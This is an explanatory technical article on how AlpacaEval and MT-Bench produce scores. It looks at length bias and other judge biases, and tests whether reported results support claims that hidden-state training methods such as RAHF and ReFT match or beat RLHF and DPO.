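# Length and judge biases in AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and what they mean for claims that hidden-state methods match RLHF and DPO

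## How AlpacaEval and MT-Bench turn a judge's choices into a score

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are automatic tests of how well chat models answer requests in ordinary language. Many requests, such as one for a travel blog post or for advice on business etiquette in Japan, have no single right answer that a program could check. Both tests therefore use a second language model, usually a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, as a judge of how good the answers are. The tests date from 2023, and researchers often use them to compare training methods. Several papers use the scores to claim that a method which works on a model's hidden states, its internal vectors, aligns the model with human preferences as well as the two standard methods, RLHF and DPO. How well the scores support that claim depends first on what the judge is given and how the software turns its verdicts into a number.

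### Preference alignment and hidden states

Preference alignment comes late in training, after a model has learned to predict text and usually to follow instructions. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled, and train the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. The labels can come from a model instead of people. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

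Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts by fitting a reward model to the labelled pairs to predict how much a rater would like an answer. Developers then train the language model, often with an algorithm called PPO, to write answers that score well under the reward model. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference copy of itself from before this training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Take a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. Let m be the log-probability that the model gives the chosen answer minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one, less the same difference in the reference copy. Training lowers the quantity

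loss = −log σ(β × m)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls as m grows, so the model comes to favour the chosen answer more strongly than the reference copy does. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, a recent variant of the method, point out that a pair the model already separates well has less and less effect on training.

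Hidden states are the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a language model computes at each layer for every word or piece of a word in a text. The model uses the last layer's vectors to compute the probabilities of the next word. RLHF and DPO train the model toward a target for the text it writes, and the hidden states change only as a by-product. A hidden-state method sets a target for the vectors themselves or changes them directly. It may add a fixed vector at some layer while the model is writing, or train the model so that its vectors move toward a chosen pattern. Either way, the judge in AlpacaEval or MT-Bench sees only the text the model produces.

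### AlpacaEval

A group at Stanford University assembled the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval from several earlier collections. Each instruction calls for one answer, with no follow-up. The documentation of AlpacaEval sets out the procedure:

1. The tested model answers all 805 instructions.
2. The software pairs each answer with the baseline answer to the same instruction. The baseline answers come from one model and stay the same for every model tested.
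3. It puts the two answers in random order, since judges tend to favour one position, and inserts them into a fixed prompt.
4. The judge indicates which answer is better.
5. The software records a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is a full preference for the tested model's answer, and averages the 805 numbers.

That average, as a percentage, is the raw win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

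win rate(m, b) = 100 × E[f(z_m, z_b, x)]

where x is an instruction, z_m and z_b are the answers of the tested model and of the baseline model, f is the judge's probability of preferring z_m, and E is the average over the instructions. A model that meets its own answers scores exactly 50%. If model A scores 60% against model B, then B scores 40% against A.

AlpacaEval 1 and AlpacaEval 2 use the same instructions but differ in their baseline answers, judge and scoring. In AlpacaEval 1, the baseline answers come from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and GPT-4 ranks the two answers, so each comparison is a win or a loss. AlpacaEval 2, the default since January 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo both for the baseline answers and as the judge. The judge replies with a single token that identifies the better answer, and the software uses the probability of that token instead of just the choice, so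 a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one.

Three invented instructions show the arithmetic:

| Instruction | Judge's probability for the tested answer | As a plain win or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how US states got their names | 0.95 | 1 |
| Suggest a dinner for six | 0.55 | 1 |
| Correct the grammar of a letter | 0.15 | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The win rate is 55% if the software averages probabilities and 67% if it counts wins. A rival model that gets 0.55 on all three instructions would also average 55%, but it would score 100% by counting wins because it wins every comparison. The counting rule can therefore affect how two models rank as well as their scores.

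The change of baseline moved win rates much further. GPT-4's fell from 95.3% in AlpacaEval 1 to 23.6% in AlpacaEval 2, and that of Alpaca 7B, a small model from Stanford, fell from 26.5% to 2.6%. A win rate therefore means little unless the paper names the version. In AlpacaEval 2, 50% means only that the judge rates a model's answers about as highly as GPT-4 Turbo's. Standard errors on the AlpacaEval 1 leaderboard were as high as 1.7 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two between similar methods could be due to chance in which instructions were chosen.

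Since March 2024, the AlpacaEval leaderboard has also included a length-controlled (LC) win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the tested answers were as long as the baseline answers. Most recent papers report both win rates.

### MT-Bench

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench by hand for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. There are ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. In one, the model has to write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

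MT-Bench usually has GPT-4 grade one answer at a time, with no baseline answer for comparison. GPT-4 writes a short explanation and gives a grade from 1 to 10. For the second turn, it reads the whole conversation and grades the second answer. The grading prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. It doesn't include the instruction to ignore length that Zheng and colleagues put in their prompt for comparing two answers.

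Judging math needed extra care because GPT-4 tended to accept wrong solutions, even to problems it could solve. In a trial on ten math questions, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 comparisons. When the prompt also included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately, the number fell to 3.

MT-Bench has 80 questions with two turns each, and a model's score is the average of its 160 grades. A model with 8 on every first turn and 6 on every second would score 7.0. Among the first models tested, GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, the open chat model Vicuna-13B scored 6.39, and LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, scored 2.61.

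The scale separates models of very different quality, but it is much worse at separating models that are close. Zheng and colleagues warned that grading answers singly may miss small differences between two models, and that the grades may shift if the judge changes. The first problem appears in the results of Qu and colleagues, who trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with eleven preference methods. Six of the eleven scored either 6.8 or 6.9 on MT-Bench, though their raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 15.1% to 21.1%. When a paper finds two methods level on MT-Bench, the test may simply be too coarse to tell them apart.

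### Cost, speed and agreement with human raters

These tests spread in large part because they are cheap. A full run of AlpacaEval 2 costs less than $10 in OpenAI fees and takes under three minutes. The Stanford group paid human raters $300 per thousand comparisons, which took them about ten hours. The GPT-4 judge of AlpacaEval 1 made the same number of comparisons for $13.60 in 24 minutes. A team that trains dozens of model variants can afford to test each one with a judge, but could hardly afford to test them all with human raters.

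The group checked GPT-4's choices against people's. Four crowd workers each compared the same pairs of answers on about 650 instructions. The group measured how often each worker's vote matched the majority of the other three, then did the same calculation for GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for individual workers.

These figures are weak evidence that GPT-4 judges better than people do, since a coin flip would score 50% and a rule that always picks the longer answer scored 62.2%. They also combine two kinds of disagreement, erratic votes and consistent bias. Single human votes departed from the majority 34.3% of the time, while GPT-4 departed from its own usual choice only 14.6% of the time. Yet GPT-4's usual choice differed from the human majority on 28.4% of the instructions, though the maintainers think this figure is too high because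 four votes are too few to establish what most people would choose. A win rate is an average over hundreds of instructions, which largely cancels out erratic votes but doesn't remove a consistent bias.

For comparing methods, the judge's agreement with people on whole models matters more than its agreement on single answers. Across the 22 models for which AlpacaEval has human votes, the win rates from people and from GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that the judge can put a varied group of models in roughly the right order. The group consisted of six OpenAI models, thirteen trained with RLHF methods, two with ordinary supervised training and one untuned LLaMA. It included no hidden-state methods, so applying the correlation to them is extrapolation. Both validation figures are for the AlpacaEval 1 judge, not its successor.

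For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, most of them graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Counting ties, the figures for first-turn answers were 66% and 63%. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, which made many of the choices easy. Agreement was close to 100% when one model was far better than the other, but about 70% when the two were close in quality, as they would be if hidden-state training matched or slightly beat DPO.

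### From a high win rate to "aligned"

Anyone who concludes from a high win rate that a method aligns a model with human preferences is assuming that the judge agrees with human raters, that the raters' choices reflect what people really prefer, and that results on the test's prompts carry over to general use. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the other two are right.

The agreement figures measure how often the judge's choices match those of human raters, but a judge that usually agrees with people can still have biases that they lack or have less strongly. The best known are length bias, which is preferring longer answers beyond what their content merits, and self-preference, which is rating its own answers higher than human raters or unrelated judges do. Scores also need caution when a model was trained on UltraFeedback, because the model has learned from GPT-4's ratings and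 is then judged by GPT-4. A high score may reflect GPT-4's preferences in both the training data and the judging.

Even if a judge agreed perfectly with human raters, that would not show that it measures what people want. The human votes behind AlpacaEval came from 16 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and its maintainers found that these workers often favoured style, such as length and lists, over factual accuracy. The maintainers also acknowledge that their checks do not establish whether a win rate against one reference model is a sound way to evaluate models. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of anonymous models, draws on far more raters, but Dubois and colleagues call it only a "silver standard" because internet users may also judge by surface features and miss factual errors.

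Dubois and colleagues describe AlpacaEval's prompts as relatively simple English instructions. The maintainers warn that these prompts may not represent advanced use and probably make the gap between the strongest models and the open ones look smaller than it is. However, win rates on them closely tracked win rates on requests that people had typed into a public demo of the Alpaca model (R² = 0.97). This supports generalizing from AlpacaEval to casual chat with a small assistant, but not to long technical work or conversations in other languages.

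Neither test measures safety. Zheng and colleagues write that their paper "largely neglects safety", although they consider honesty and harmlessness crucial for a chat assistant. AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows instructions, not the harm it could do, and its documentation says that it "should not replace human evaluation in high-stake decision-making". A paper that calls a model "aligned" based on these scores uses the word narrowly.

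### The tests in 2026

Researchers still use both tests to compare training methods on small open models. Qu and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores as their main results on general chat for two 8-billion-parameter models. On the Llama model, their variant of DPO raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 17.7% to 21.1% and the MT-Bench score from 6.6 to 6.9.

AlpacaEval is barely maintained now. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide to the test, the official leaderboard last changed on December 27, 2024, so it lists no leading model from 2025 or 2026. OpenTrain AI's *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* page reports that, as of August 2026, the code had last changed on August 9, 2025. The maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025.

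AlpacaEval 2's standard judge is gpt-4-1106-preview, a release of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* scheduled for shutdown in October 2026. After the shutdown, researchers can still use the saved baseline answers, but they will need a different judge to compare new answers with them. Klu cautions that scores from another judge are not comparable with those on the published leaderboard.

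## The result to be tested: hidden-state training scored above RLHF and DPO

One of the most direct claims for hidden-state training comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) at Fudan University, whose paper *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* introduced Representation Alignment from Human Feedback (RAHF). They compared RAHF with RLHF, DPO and two simpler methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model, and RAHF had the highest win rates on AlpacaEval 1. The paper appeared at ACL, a major language-processing conference, in August 2024.

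Liu and colleagues argue for a new method on the grounds that RLHF training is unstable and sensitive to settings, while DPO learns directly from the labeled pairs, so wrong labels can do more harm. Their method, RAHF, draws on representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2023. Representation engineering finds how a model's hidden states change with a concept such as honesty, then pushes the hidden states in that direction. RAHF applies this idea to preferences in general.

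### How RAHF works

RAHF starts from a base model, in this case Meta's Llama-2-7B after three passes through Helpful and Harmless, a set of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. The developers first teach a model to tell good answers from bad ones, then measure how its hidden states differ between the two, and finally train the base model to reproduce an enlarged version of that difference. Although the method's name includes "human feedback", the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 provided the feedback.

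The method has two variants, which differ mainly in the first stage. RAHF-SCIT (for "single contrastive instruction tuning") trains one model with two opposite instructions. One tells the model that it is a good, respectful and honest assistant, and the other that it is a bad, disrespectful and dishonest one. The model learns to give preferred answers under the good instruction and rejected answers under the bad one. For any answer, let P⁺ be its log-probability under the instruction that matches it, and P⁻ its log-probability under the opposite instruction. Training lowers the sum, over all answers, of

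loss = −[P⁺ + log(exp(P⁺) / (exp(P⁺) + exp(P⁻)))]

The second term equals log σ(P⁺ − P⁻), which has the same logistic form as the DPO loss. DPO compares two answers to one prompt, whereas RAHF-SCIT compares the same answer under two instructions. Liu and colleagues dropped the supervised part of the loss, apparently the standalone P⁺ term, in their experiments.

RAHF-Dual instead trains two copies of the base model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one on the preferred answers and the other on the rejected ones.

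In the second stage, the developers run the same question and answer through the network twice, once with each instruction. RAHF-SCIT uses its single model both times. RAHF-Dual sends the text with the good instruction to the preferred model and the text with the bad instruction to the other. Because the answer is identical in both runs, the hidden states line up token by token, and the developers can subtract one set from the other:

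v = A⁺ − A⁻

Here A⁺ and A⁻ are the hidden states at a given layer under the good and bad instructions, and v is the difference vector.

The third stage returns to the base model and adds a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights that work alongside the model's frozen ones. Training moves the adapted model's hidden states toward the base model's hidden states plus a multiple of v:

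loss = ‖A_adapted − (A_base + α × v)‖

The constant α scales the difference vector, and Liu and colleagues set it to 5. They applied the loss to every second layer between the 10th and the 20th of the model's 32. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, (0.4, 0.1) under the good instruction and (0.3, 0.3) under the bad one. The difference vector would be (0.1, −0.2). Adding 5 times that vector to a base hidden state of (0.3, 0.2) would give a target of (0.8, −0.8), well beyond the values either instruction produced.

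RAHF is a hidden-state method because this last loss contains no word probabilities. Its first stage still trains on text in the usual way, so RAHF adds to text-based training more than it replaces it.

### The scores on Llama-2-7B

Liu and colleagues compared RAHF with SFT on the preferred answers, PPO-based RLHF, DPO, and hindsight instruction relabeling (HIR), which rewrites feedback as instructions and trains on them. The last column below averages six knowledge and reasoning tests that have fixed answers and need no judge.

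| Method | AlpacaEval 1 win rate (%) | MT-Bench score | Fixed-answer tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (PPO) | 44.69 | 4.784 | 56.22 |
| HIR | 61.81 | 4.541 | 55.39 |
| SFT on preferred answers | 73.48 | 4.772 | 55.94 |
| DPO | 83.68 | 5.678 | 56.50 |
| RAHF-Dual | 86.98 | 5.736 | 56.58 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 87.44 | 5.506 | 57.27 |

On AlpacaEval 1, both RAHF variants beat everything else, with RAHF-SCIT first. On MT-Bench, RAHF-Dual was barely ahead of DPO, and RAHF-SCIT was behind DPO. SFT was 29 points ahead of PPO on AlpacaEval 1 but level with it on MT-Bench. GPT-4 judged both tests, so these differences must come from the questions, the way the tests use the judge, or chance.

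Liu and colleagues describe RAHF's MT-Bench results more favourably than their detailed table supports. They write that RAHF had the highest first-turn score in six of the eight categories and was notably better in science and technology. In the table, a RAHF variant leads in four categories: roleplay, reasoning, math and the humanities. DPO leads in science and technology, with 9.1 against 8.7 for RAHF-SCIT and 8.3 for RAHF-Dual. The table's first-turn average of 6.013 for SFT, which would put it close to DPO, is probably a misprint. SFT's eight category scores average 5.156, and its final score of 4.772 is consistent with that lower figure.

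Both the text-based stage and the hidden-state stages seem to contribute. Liu and colleagues trained RAHF-Dual's preferred model with the same settings as the SFT baseline, so the rise from 73.48% to 86.98% is a fair estimate of what the rest of the method added, although that part also drew on rejected answers that SFT never used. When the group skipped the preference-learning stage and used representation engineering alone, the model scored 4.407 on MT-Bench. A version that also used the preferred answers scored 5.219, which is still below DPO's score.

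### How much could be chance

AlpacaEval 1 records each comparison as a win or a loss, so the standard error of a win rate has a simple formula. For a model that wins a share p of the 805 comparisons, the standard error in percentage points is

SE = 100 × √(p(1 − p) / 805)

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a chat model, also called Zephyr, trained with DPO. The paper reports a win rate of 90.60% with a standard error of 1.03, and the formula gives the same standard error for that win rate.

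The standard error is 1.17 points for RAHF-SCIT and 1.30 for DPO. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.17² + 1.30²) = 1.75 points. RAHF-SCIT's lead of 3.76 points over DPO is 2.1 standard errors. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the methods were equally good. RAHF-Dual's lead of 3.30 points is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The 0.46-point difference between the two RAHF variants is too small to show that either is better.

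The two results aren't independent, however, because both models answered the same instructions. A gap of 3.76 points is about 30 instructions out of 805. The standard error of that gap depends on how many instructions one model won and the other lost. If the results were independent, there would be about 200 such instructions, split roughly 115 to 85. If the models tended to win and lose on the same instructions, there might be only 100, split 65 to 35, and the gap would be three standard errors. The actual number can't be worked out from the published totals, but accounting for the shared instructions would probably make the gap more significant. Chance in the choice of instructions is therefore a weak explanation for RAHF's lead.

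Random variation between training runs is harder to rule out. The tables give one score per method, so they don't show how much that score would change if the method were trained again with the same settings. RAHF was also tested in two versions, which raises the odds that at least one would come out ahead by chance.

MT-Bench is much less precise. RAHF-Dual's lead of 0.058 over DPO is about nine points in total across 160 grades. RAHF-Dual beats DPO by 0.80 in reasoning and 0.55 in math, but trails by 0.69 in extraction and 0.63 in science and technology. Treating the eight category differences as a sample gives a standard error of roughly 0.21, nearly four times the lead. By the same calculation, RAHF-SCIT's deficit of 0.17 against DPO has a standard error of 0.17. MT-Bench is therefore too imprecise to confirm or contradict AlpacaEval 1's ranking of RAHF-SCIT and DPO.

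In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) proposed a variant of DPO that scored 8.03 on MT-Bench, against 8.01 for the original. They wrote that 80 questions scored on a ten-point scale cannot resolve a gap of 0.02, and they did not interpret it as a difference between the methods.

However, sampling error can't explain why the two benchmarks give different results for PPO and SFT. The gap between the methods is 29 points on AlpacaEval 1, more than twelve standard errors. On MT-Bench it is 0.012, with a standard error of roughly 0.27.

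### The repeat on Mistral-7B

Liu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Mistral-7B, a stronger open model of the same size. They left out PPO and RAHF-SCIT.

| Test | SFT on preferred answers | DPO | RAHF-Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 win rate (%) | 87.24 | 91.63 | 94.19 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 5.44 | 5.54 | 6.04 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 4.83 | 4.81 | 6.08 |
| MT-Bench, final score | 5.14 | 5.18 | 6.06 |

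This time RAHF-Dual leads on both tests. Its lead on AlpacaEval 1 is 2.56 points, again about two standard errors. Finding the same order with two separate models is better evidence than either result alone. The MT-Bench lead of 0.88 is also far larger than the one on Llama-2-7B, and probably too large to be due to chance.

The MT-Bench result depends on an unusually weak DPO baseline. Tunstall and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B with DPO on UltraFeedback, and their model, Zephyr, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 5.18 for the DPO model of Liu and colleagues. Zephyr would have beaten RAHF-Dual easily, and so would the version before DPO, which scored 6.64. Yet the two DPO models had nearly the same win rate on AlpacaEval 1, with 90.60% for Zephyr and 91.63% for Liu and colleagues' model.

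The starting models probably account for part of the difference. Tunstall and colleagues first trained theirs on about 200,000 multi-turn dialogues from UltraChat, which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote. Liu and colleagues used Anthropic's dialogues for that step. Much of RAHF-Dual's advantage comes from the second turn, where their DPO model did poorly, so RAHF may have repaired a weakness that a better starting model wouldn't have had. We can't tell from these numbers whether it would also improve on Zephyr.

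### The PPO baseline

The claim that RAHF outperforms RLHF is based on a single PPO model, which did strangely badly. It scored 44.69% on AlpacaEval 1, far below the 73.48% that the group got by simply training a model to imitate the preferred answers.

Other teams' PPO models scored much higher. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, the paper that introduced the dataset, used PPO to raise a 13-billion-parameter model from 80.7% to 86.3% on AlpacaEval 1. Tunstall and colleagues list Xwin-LM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, at 87.83%, slightly above RAHF-SCIT. Llama-2-Chat 7B, Meta's RLHF-trained chat version of the model that Liu and colleagues used, scored lower, at 71.40%, according to the leaderboard scores in *ReFT* (2024), a paper about another hidden-state method. These models differ in data and starting point, so they don't show what PPO would have scored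 in a fair comparison with RAHF, but they do show that RLHF can score well above 44.69%.

One possible explanation is that DPO and PPO started from different models. In their main text, Liu and colleagues write that every method began from the base model tuned on Anthropic's dialogues, but in the appendix they write that DPO used RAHF-Dual's preferred model as its reference model. DPO training normally starts from its reference model. If it did here, DPO began with a model that had already learned to imitate UltraFeedback's preferred answers, while PPO began with one that hadn't.

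That could have affected the length of PPO's answers. Cui and colleagues report that answers average 95 tokens in the "helpful" part of Anthropic's dataset and 305 in UltraFeedback. SFT trains the model to imitate the long answers directly, while PPO trains it on answers it writes itself, with a penalty that keeps it near its starting point. A model that starts with short answers may keep writing short answers even as their content improves.

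The category scores fit this explanation. On MT-Bench, PPO trails SFT by 1.6 points in the humanities, where questions often require an essay, but leads by 0.85 in reasoning and 0.7 in coding. It also slightly outscores SFT on the tests with fixed answers, so PPO doesn't seem to have damaged the model's knowledge. The explanation is still a guess, because each category has only ten questions and there are no published answer lengths.

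The choice of reward model can also matter. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) ran PPO with four reward models and got raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 between 25.7% and 31.6%. A single PPO run with one reward model therefore doesn't represent RLHF well. The comparison with DPO deserves more weight because DPO was a competent baseline on AlpacaEval 1 and hidden-state training beat it by a margin small enough for judge bias to matter.

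### Missing lengths and missing contests

Liu and colleagues don't report how long the models' answers were. If RAHF's answers were longer than DPO's, some or all of its lead could come from length bias. If they were about the same length, the bias might raise both scores but would have little effect on their order. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, list the average answer length, standard error and length-controlled win rate next to each AlpacaEval 2 score. The RAHF group first released its paper before the length-controlled measure existed, but it could easily have included average lengths.

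The few answers that Liu and colleagues printed in full give some reason for concern. One prompt asked for an executive summary of a website called Lottadigital. The PPO model wrote a single paragraph of about 60 words, DPO wrote six numbered sections, and RAHF-SCIT wrote eight, covering topics from market size to marketing strategy. The researchers praised the RAHF answers as more comprehensive and insightful. But the answers contradicted each other about what the company was. PPO's described a marketing agency, while those from DPO and RAHF-Dual described a lottery platform in Malta and listed different industry awards for it, so at least some of the detail was made up. One example that the researchers chose can't establish that RAHF's answers are longer on average, but it does show how a longer answer can be mistaken for a better one.

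The group also didn't ask GPT-4 to compare RAHF's answers with DPO's directly. Human raters did make that comparison, and they preferred RAHF more often than DPO but frequently called a tie. AlpacaEval 1 compares each model only with text-davinci-003. RAHF-SCIT beat that baseline on 87.44% of the instructions and DPO beat it on 83.68%, so at least 71% of the instructions must have been wins for both. Both models get full credit for those wins, even if one's answer is much better than the other's, so the ranking depends entirely on the remaining instructions.

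A model can therefore have a higher win rate against the baseline and still lose a direct comparison. For example, model A might beat the baseline on 90 of 100 instructions and model B on 80. If a judge preferred B's answer to A's on 60 of the instructions where both beat the baseline, B would win the direct comparison regardless of the other 40. This may be unlikely for two models derived from the same base, but AlpacaEval 1 can't rule it out.

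### ReFT and the top of the AlpacaEval 1 scale

RAHF isn't the only hidden-state method with high scores on AlpacaEval 1. ReFT, short for representation finetuning, leaves all of a model's weights frozen and learns small edits to its hidden states. Its main version, LoReFT, changes a hidden state h as follows:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of the matrix R pick out a few directions in the hidden state. Rh is the hidden state's current position along those directions, and Wh + b is the learned position that replaces it. Everything outside those directions stays the same. The edits apply only at some layers and only to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. Unlike RAHF, ReFT has no target for the hidden states. It trains R, W and b to make the model more likely to write the example answers, as in ordinary SFT, and uses no rejected answers.

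A Llama-2-7B model trained with LoReFT on UltraFeedback had a win rate of 85.60% on AlpacaEval 1, averaged over two runs. That was within one point of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 86.30%, though the number of parameters LoReFT trained was only 0.0039% of the model's total. With just 1,000 training examples, the win rate was 81.91%, which suggests that the benchmark largely rewards a style of answering that a model can learn from little data.

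*Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from the same Fudan group, supplied the competing scores. Its own hidden-state method, RED, multiplies hidden states by one learned vector and adds another. RED scored 81.69%, against 81.48% for LoRA and 80.93% for training all the weights. These gaps are all smaller than one standard error. LoReFT's lead over full training is 4.67 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. That lead may be partly due to how the two teams made their selections. The ReFT team chose its settings by win rate on a separate set of instructions, whereas Wu and colleagues picked their checkpoints by performance on a test of truthfulness.

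LoReFT scored 85.60% and Liu and colleagues' DPO model scored 83.68%, but this comparison is not safe evidence that supervised hidden-state training beats DPO without any rejected answers. Wu and colleagues got 80.93% when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, while Liu and colleagues got 73.48% from nominally the same SFT. The two papers share several authors and the same cleaned version of the dataset, but differ in the preceding training, the number of passes through the data and the settings for generating text. These differences moved the score by 7.45 points, twice the gap between RAHF-SCIT and DPO. On MT-Bench, Wu and colleagues' SFT model scored lower than Liu and colleagues', at 4.354 against 4.772.

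The judge may also have changed between papers. *Camels in a Changing Climate*, a 2023 paper on the Tülu 2 models, notes that AlpacaEval did not specify at the time which release of GPT-4 to use as the judge.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo also makes LoReFT sound more impressive than it is. AlpacaEval 1 compresses the scores of strong models near the top of its scale, because almost any competent answer beats its old baseline, text-davinci-003. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 86.30% against that baseline, and GPT-4 is only 9 points higher. On the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, the same release of GPT-3.5 Turbo has a raw win rate of 9.2%, less than half of GPT-4's.

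RAHF's AlpacaEval 1 scores are also in this crowded range. The Llama-2 model with RAHF-SCIT is a point above GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the Mistral model with RAHF-Dual is about a point below GPT-4. On MT-Bench, the same two models score 5.5 and 6.1, while GPT-3.5 scores 7.9 and GPT-4 9.0.

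## Experiments on answer length

The paper by Liu and colleagues doesn't report answer lengths, which matters only if the judge rewards length. A judge that prefers longer answers isn't necessarily biased, because longer answers often contain more. The cleanest test for length bias adds words without adding content. Most experiments change both, so they show how much scores can change with length, but not how much of that change the added content justifies.

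### Padding without new content

Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding any information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original, so an answer with five items became one with ten. The judges compared the padded answers with the originals, and a judge failed whenever it preferred the padded one.

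Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three judges rated an answer and an exact copy of it as a tie, so the padding must have caused the failures.

This result is encouraging for AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which both rely on versions of GPT-4. But 23 answers is a small sample, and GPT-4's true failure rate could plausibly be from 1% to 28%. GPT-4 may also resist padding less well when it grades single answers for MT-Bench, because that prompt lacks the instruction to ignore length.

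Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, ran a similar check on GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in AlpacaEval 2. They compared each of GPT-4 Turbo's own answers with the same answer repeated three times, and the repeated version won less than half the time. Answers that GPT-4 Turbo had filled with broad, unrelated detail did much worse than its ordinary answers.

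Length bias varies between judges, so results for GPT-4 may not carry over to whichever model replaces it as the AlpacaEval 2 judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured how strongly several newer models prefer answers expanded with filler, on a scale where 0 is neutral. Three, including a Llama model, preferred the expanded answers, with values from 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12. When the shorter answer had been cut off, every judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

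### Asking for shorter or longer answers

GPT-4's resistance to repetition doesn't make AlpacaEval insensitive to length. Dubois and colleagues took six models and added one sentence to the prompt. The verbose version was "Answer with as much detail as possible." The concise version asked for brevity but still wanted all the necessary information. Raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for three of the models were:

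| Model | Concise (%) | Standard (%) | Verbose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate changed by 41 points when only the requested answer length changed. Asking Claude 2.1 to be verbose raised its standard score by more than half. Alpaca 7B's score barely changed, perhaps because the model didn't follow the request. Another group tried several prompts to control the length of answers from fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models, but none of the prompts worked.

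When all six models got the same instruction, their ranking was the same in every condition except the verbose one, where Claude 2.1 overtook the June 2023 release of GPT-4. Those two were within 0.2 points of each other in the other conditions. But if only one model becomes verbose, it can outscore much stronger models. Verbose Claude 2.1 scored higher than concise GPT-4 Turbo, although GPT-4 Turbo was far ahead whenever the two had the same instruction.

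Training methods can change answer length by different amounts. If a hidden-state method lengthens answers more than DPO does, or the reverse, the models' ranking may change even though neither has become more accurate or helpful.

### Desirability and information mass

A request for detail produces more content as well as more words. Hu and colleagues try to separate the two by splitting the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

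quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable, regardless of its length. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which Hu and colleagues measure by its conditional entropy given the instruction. This entropy is higher when the answer contains more varied material. Repeating a text adds no information, so a tripled answer has the same information mass as the original, and it loses because it is less desirable. A detailed answer that stays accurate has more information mass and wins.

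In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo answered the AlpacaEval instructions under five different word limits. The judge compared these answers with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Average length (words) | Average entropy | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7 |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3 |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6 |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2 |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0 |

The win rate rose steadily with answer length up to about 700 words, then fell, although entropy kept rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to a loss of desirability, because very long answers can become less consistent. That is plausible, but they have no separate measure of desirability for these answers, so they could explain any win rate that doesn't follow entropy in the same way.

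The split explains why GPT-4 can reject padding and still favor long answers, but it doesn't show whether the extra information deserved a reward. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 Turbo preferred an answer hundreds of words long, while human raters preferred a shorter one. The longer answer contained more information, but the question didn't call for it.

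### Training models to write longer answers

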